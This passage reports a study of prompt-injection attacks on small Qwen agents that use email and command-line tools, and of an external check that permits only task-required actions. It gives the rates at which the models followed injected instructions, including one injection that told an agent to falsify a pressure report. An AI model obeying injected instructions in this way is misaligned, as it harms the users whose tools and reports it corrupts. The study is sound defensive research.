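Small open-weight models, the kind most likely to run on a laptop, follow so many injections that they are a harder test for a check outside the model. Aljumaily and colleagues gave two of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, 13 tasks with tools such as email and a command line. Their strictest check, simpler than CaMeL or FIDES, allowed only the actions the user's task required. They tested each model against 156 static attacks with this check in place.

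| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposed the attacker's action | 64% | 84% |
| Check let the attack through | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The models obeyed most of the injections, but the software stopped nearly all of the resulting actions. A looser check that only limited which tools the models could use let through 42% and 67% of them. An attacker who can send mail only to approved addresses has far fewer options than one who can use the mail tool freely.

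When nobody attacked, the larger model completed 99% of its tasks with or without the strict check. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71% with the check, which also blocked the unauthorised actions it had often taken by mistake. Combining text markers with an injection detector protected the larger model even better, stopping every attack. But these attacks were static, and adaptive ones have defeated many such detectors.

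Every attack that passed the strict check came from the same task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings. The injection was an instruction to falsify the report. The check allowed the agent to write the file because that was part of the user's task, but it could not verify whether the contents were true.
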